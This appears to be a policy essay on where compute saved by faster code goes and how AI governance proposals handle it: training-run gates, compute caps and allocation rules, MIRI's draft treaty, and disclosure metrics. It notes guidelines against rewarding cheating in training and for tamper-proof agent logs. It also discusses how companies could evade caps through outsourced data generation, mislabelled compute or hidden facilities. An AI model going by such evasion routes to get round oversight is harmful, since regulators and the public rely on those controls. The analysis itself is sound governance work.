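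The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. For example, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend checking training data for tasks that reward cheating and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. In Mowshowitz's outline, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve training runs.

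Such a gate applies to the run, whatever code it uses, which is an advantage over checking only code changes. If a laboratory used a faster text generator to make a reinforcement learning run twice as long, it would still have to document the risks of the longer run, even if the generator had passed a numerical test. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could use its saved compute for a larger pre-training run and reach the gate only afterwards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, and acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases.

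Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes a version of this pacing in which outside auditors can block a company from deploying a model. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so commercial pressure will lead auditors to approve weak arguments. Thieves can also steal algorithms from a company with poor security, even if it never builds or deploys a dangerous model. Reviewing training runs before they continue would stop some dangers earlier than reviewing deployments, but it wouldn't stop the theft of a more efficient algorithm, which would let the thief train a better model with the same compute.

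As a stopgap, Westover suggests measures such as capping the compute used for AI research, for example at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. If regulators measured this cap in dollars, code that ran twice as fast would let companies do 20% of the 2026 work for the same money.

### Limits on how companies divide their compute

*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes regulating how companies allocate their compute. In its example, companies have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, with some exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities.

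A percentage cap on compute doesn't limit the amount of work, though. If a developer has 1,000 units of compute, a 5% cap allows 50. After a 1.5-fold speed-up, those 50 units do work that used to take 75, so regulators would have to cut the share to 3.3% to keep the amount of work the same. AI Futures Project would adjust the shares based on measured capabilities, which would address this problem as long as the measurements kept up.

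The publication rule discourages companies from hiding capability work in the safety share. A company that used that share to develop a faster kernel would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The customer share needs other protections, because generating text for reinforcement learning looks much like serving a customer. A company could also have an outside firm generate the text and send it back as training data. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and have auditors inside each company check how it uses its chips.

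Its simplest option is a temporary pause, in which all computing goes to outside customers. In its forecast, people keep making models cheaper to run even during the pause. Some of those improvements could also speed up text generation in reinforcement learning once the pause ends.

### MIRI's proposal to restrict research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that goes further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit some of the research that makes training more efficient. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

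The first reason given is what the proposal calls the "fast grind" of algorithmic progress, the threefold yearly fall in the operations needed to reach a given capability. MIRI contemplates a halt lasting decades. If the trend continued for just ten years, a fixed limit on operations would allow models that would have taken about 59,000 times as many operations at the start:

$$3^{10} \approx 59{,}000.$$

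This reasoning applies to better algorithms but not to faster kernels. A faster kernel doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a limit on operations would still bind a developer who obeyed it. It is more useful to a developer who cheats, because it reduces the number of chips needed to finish a run in a given time. The run of $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations would take a year on about 640 H100 chips at 30% utilization but only about 320 at 60%, and a smaller site is presumably easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that secret facilities may undermine the treaty.

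It also concedes that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argues that nothing less would prevent superintelligence. One objection is that a ban would be hard to enforce. Two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun each spent only a few thousand dollars on chip time, so inspectors who watched only large data centers would miss work like theirs. Efficiency research also has many harmless uses, since faster matrix multiplication helps programs that read medical scans as much as it helps chatbots.

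Other objections apply to slowdowns in general. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns in a 2026 report that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures, and that governments could misuse a new regulatory system. AI Futures Project worries that a long international slowdown would leave a lot of compute unused, so AI could progress very fast if the agreement collapsed. Unused efficiency improvements would add to that risk, which is a reason to support MIRI's restriction if it could be enforced. Westover supports attempting an international ban until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely.

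### Metrics that would show where saved compute goes

All the limits on allocation depend on knowing what companies do with their chips. IFP lists information that companies could publish about the automation of AI research. Three of the items bear directly on saved compute:

- how much compute a company uses for pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and serving customers
- how much goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to experiments designed by people
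- how fast its models improve in "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with gains from better methods, and what drives the improvement

The first item is the most useful, but only if it includes the number of operations in each category as well as the chip-hours. The company in the earlier example uses a fifth of its chip-hours for its main run and makes all its code 1.5 times as fast. If it keeps dividing its chip-hours the same way, the percentages and the chip-hours don't change, although every activity gets 1.5 times as much done. Outsiders would see that increase only in the operation counts. If operations stayed the same and chip-hours fell by a third, the company would have used the saving to lower its bill. If operations rose in only one category, it would have used the saving for that category.

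The second item would show whether agents were getting the freed compute. The third would capture better algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but it might not separate faster code from new chips, since both let a company do more operations. Other measures on the list, such as how often people review AI's work, would help outsiders judge how much control people keep, but they wouldn't show where the compute went. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index wouldn't show that either, because it measures shares of work.

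IFP thinks companies should publish these figures voluntarily. It argues that publishing the industry's general technical metrics would reveal little because most frontier developers already know them, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs commercial concerns. IFP does not recommend a legal requirement, so a company that disagreed could still withhold its figures. The auditors in AI Futures Project's plan would have access to such records even if the company never published them.
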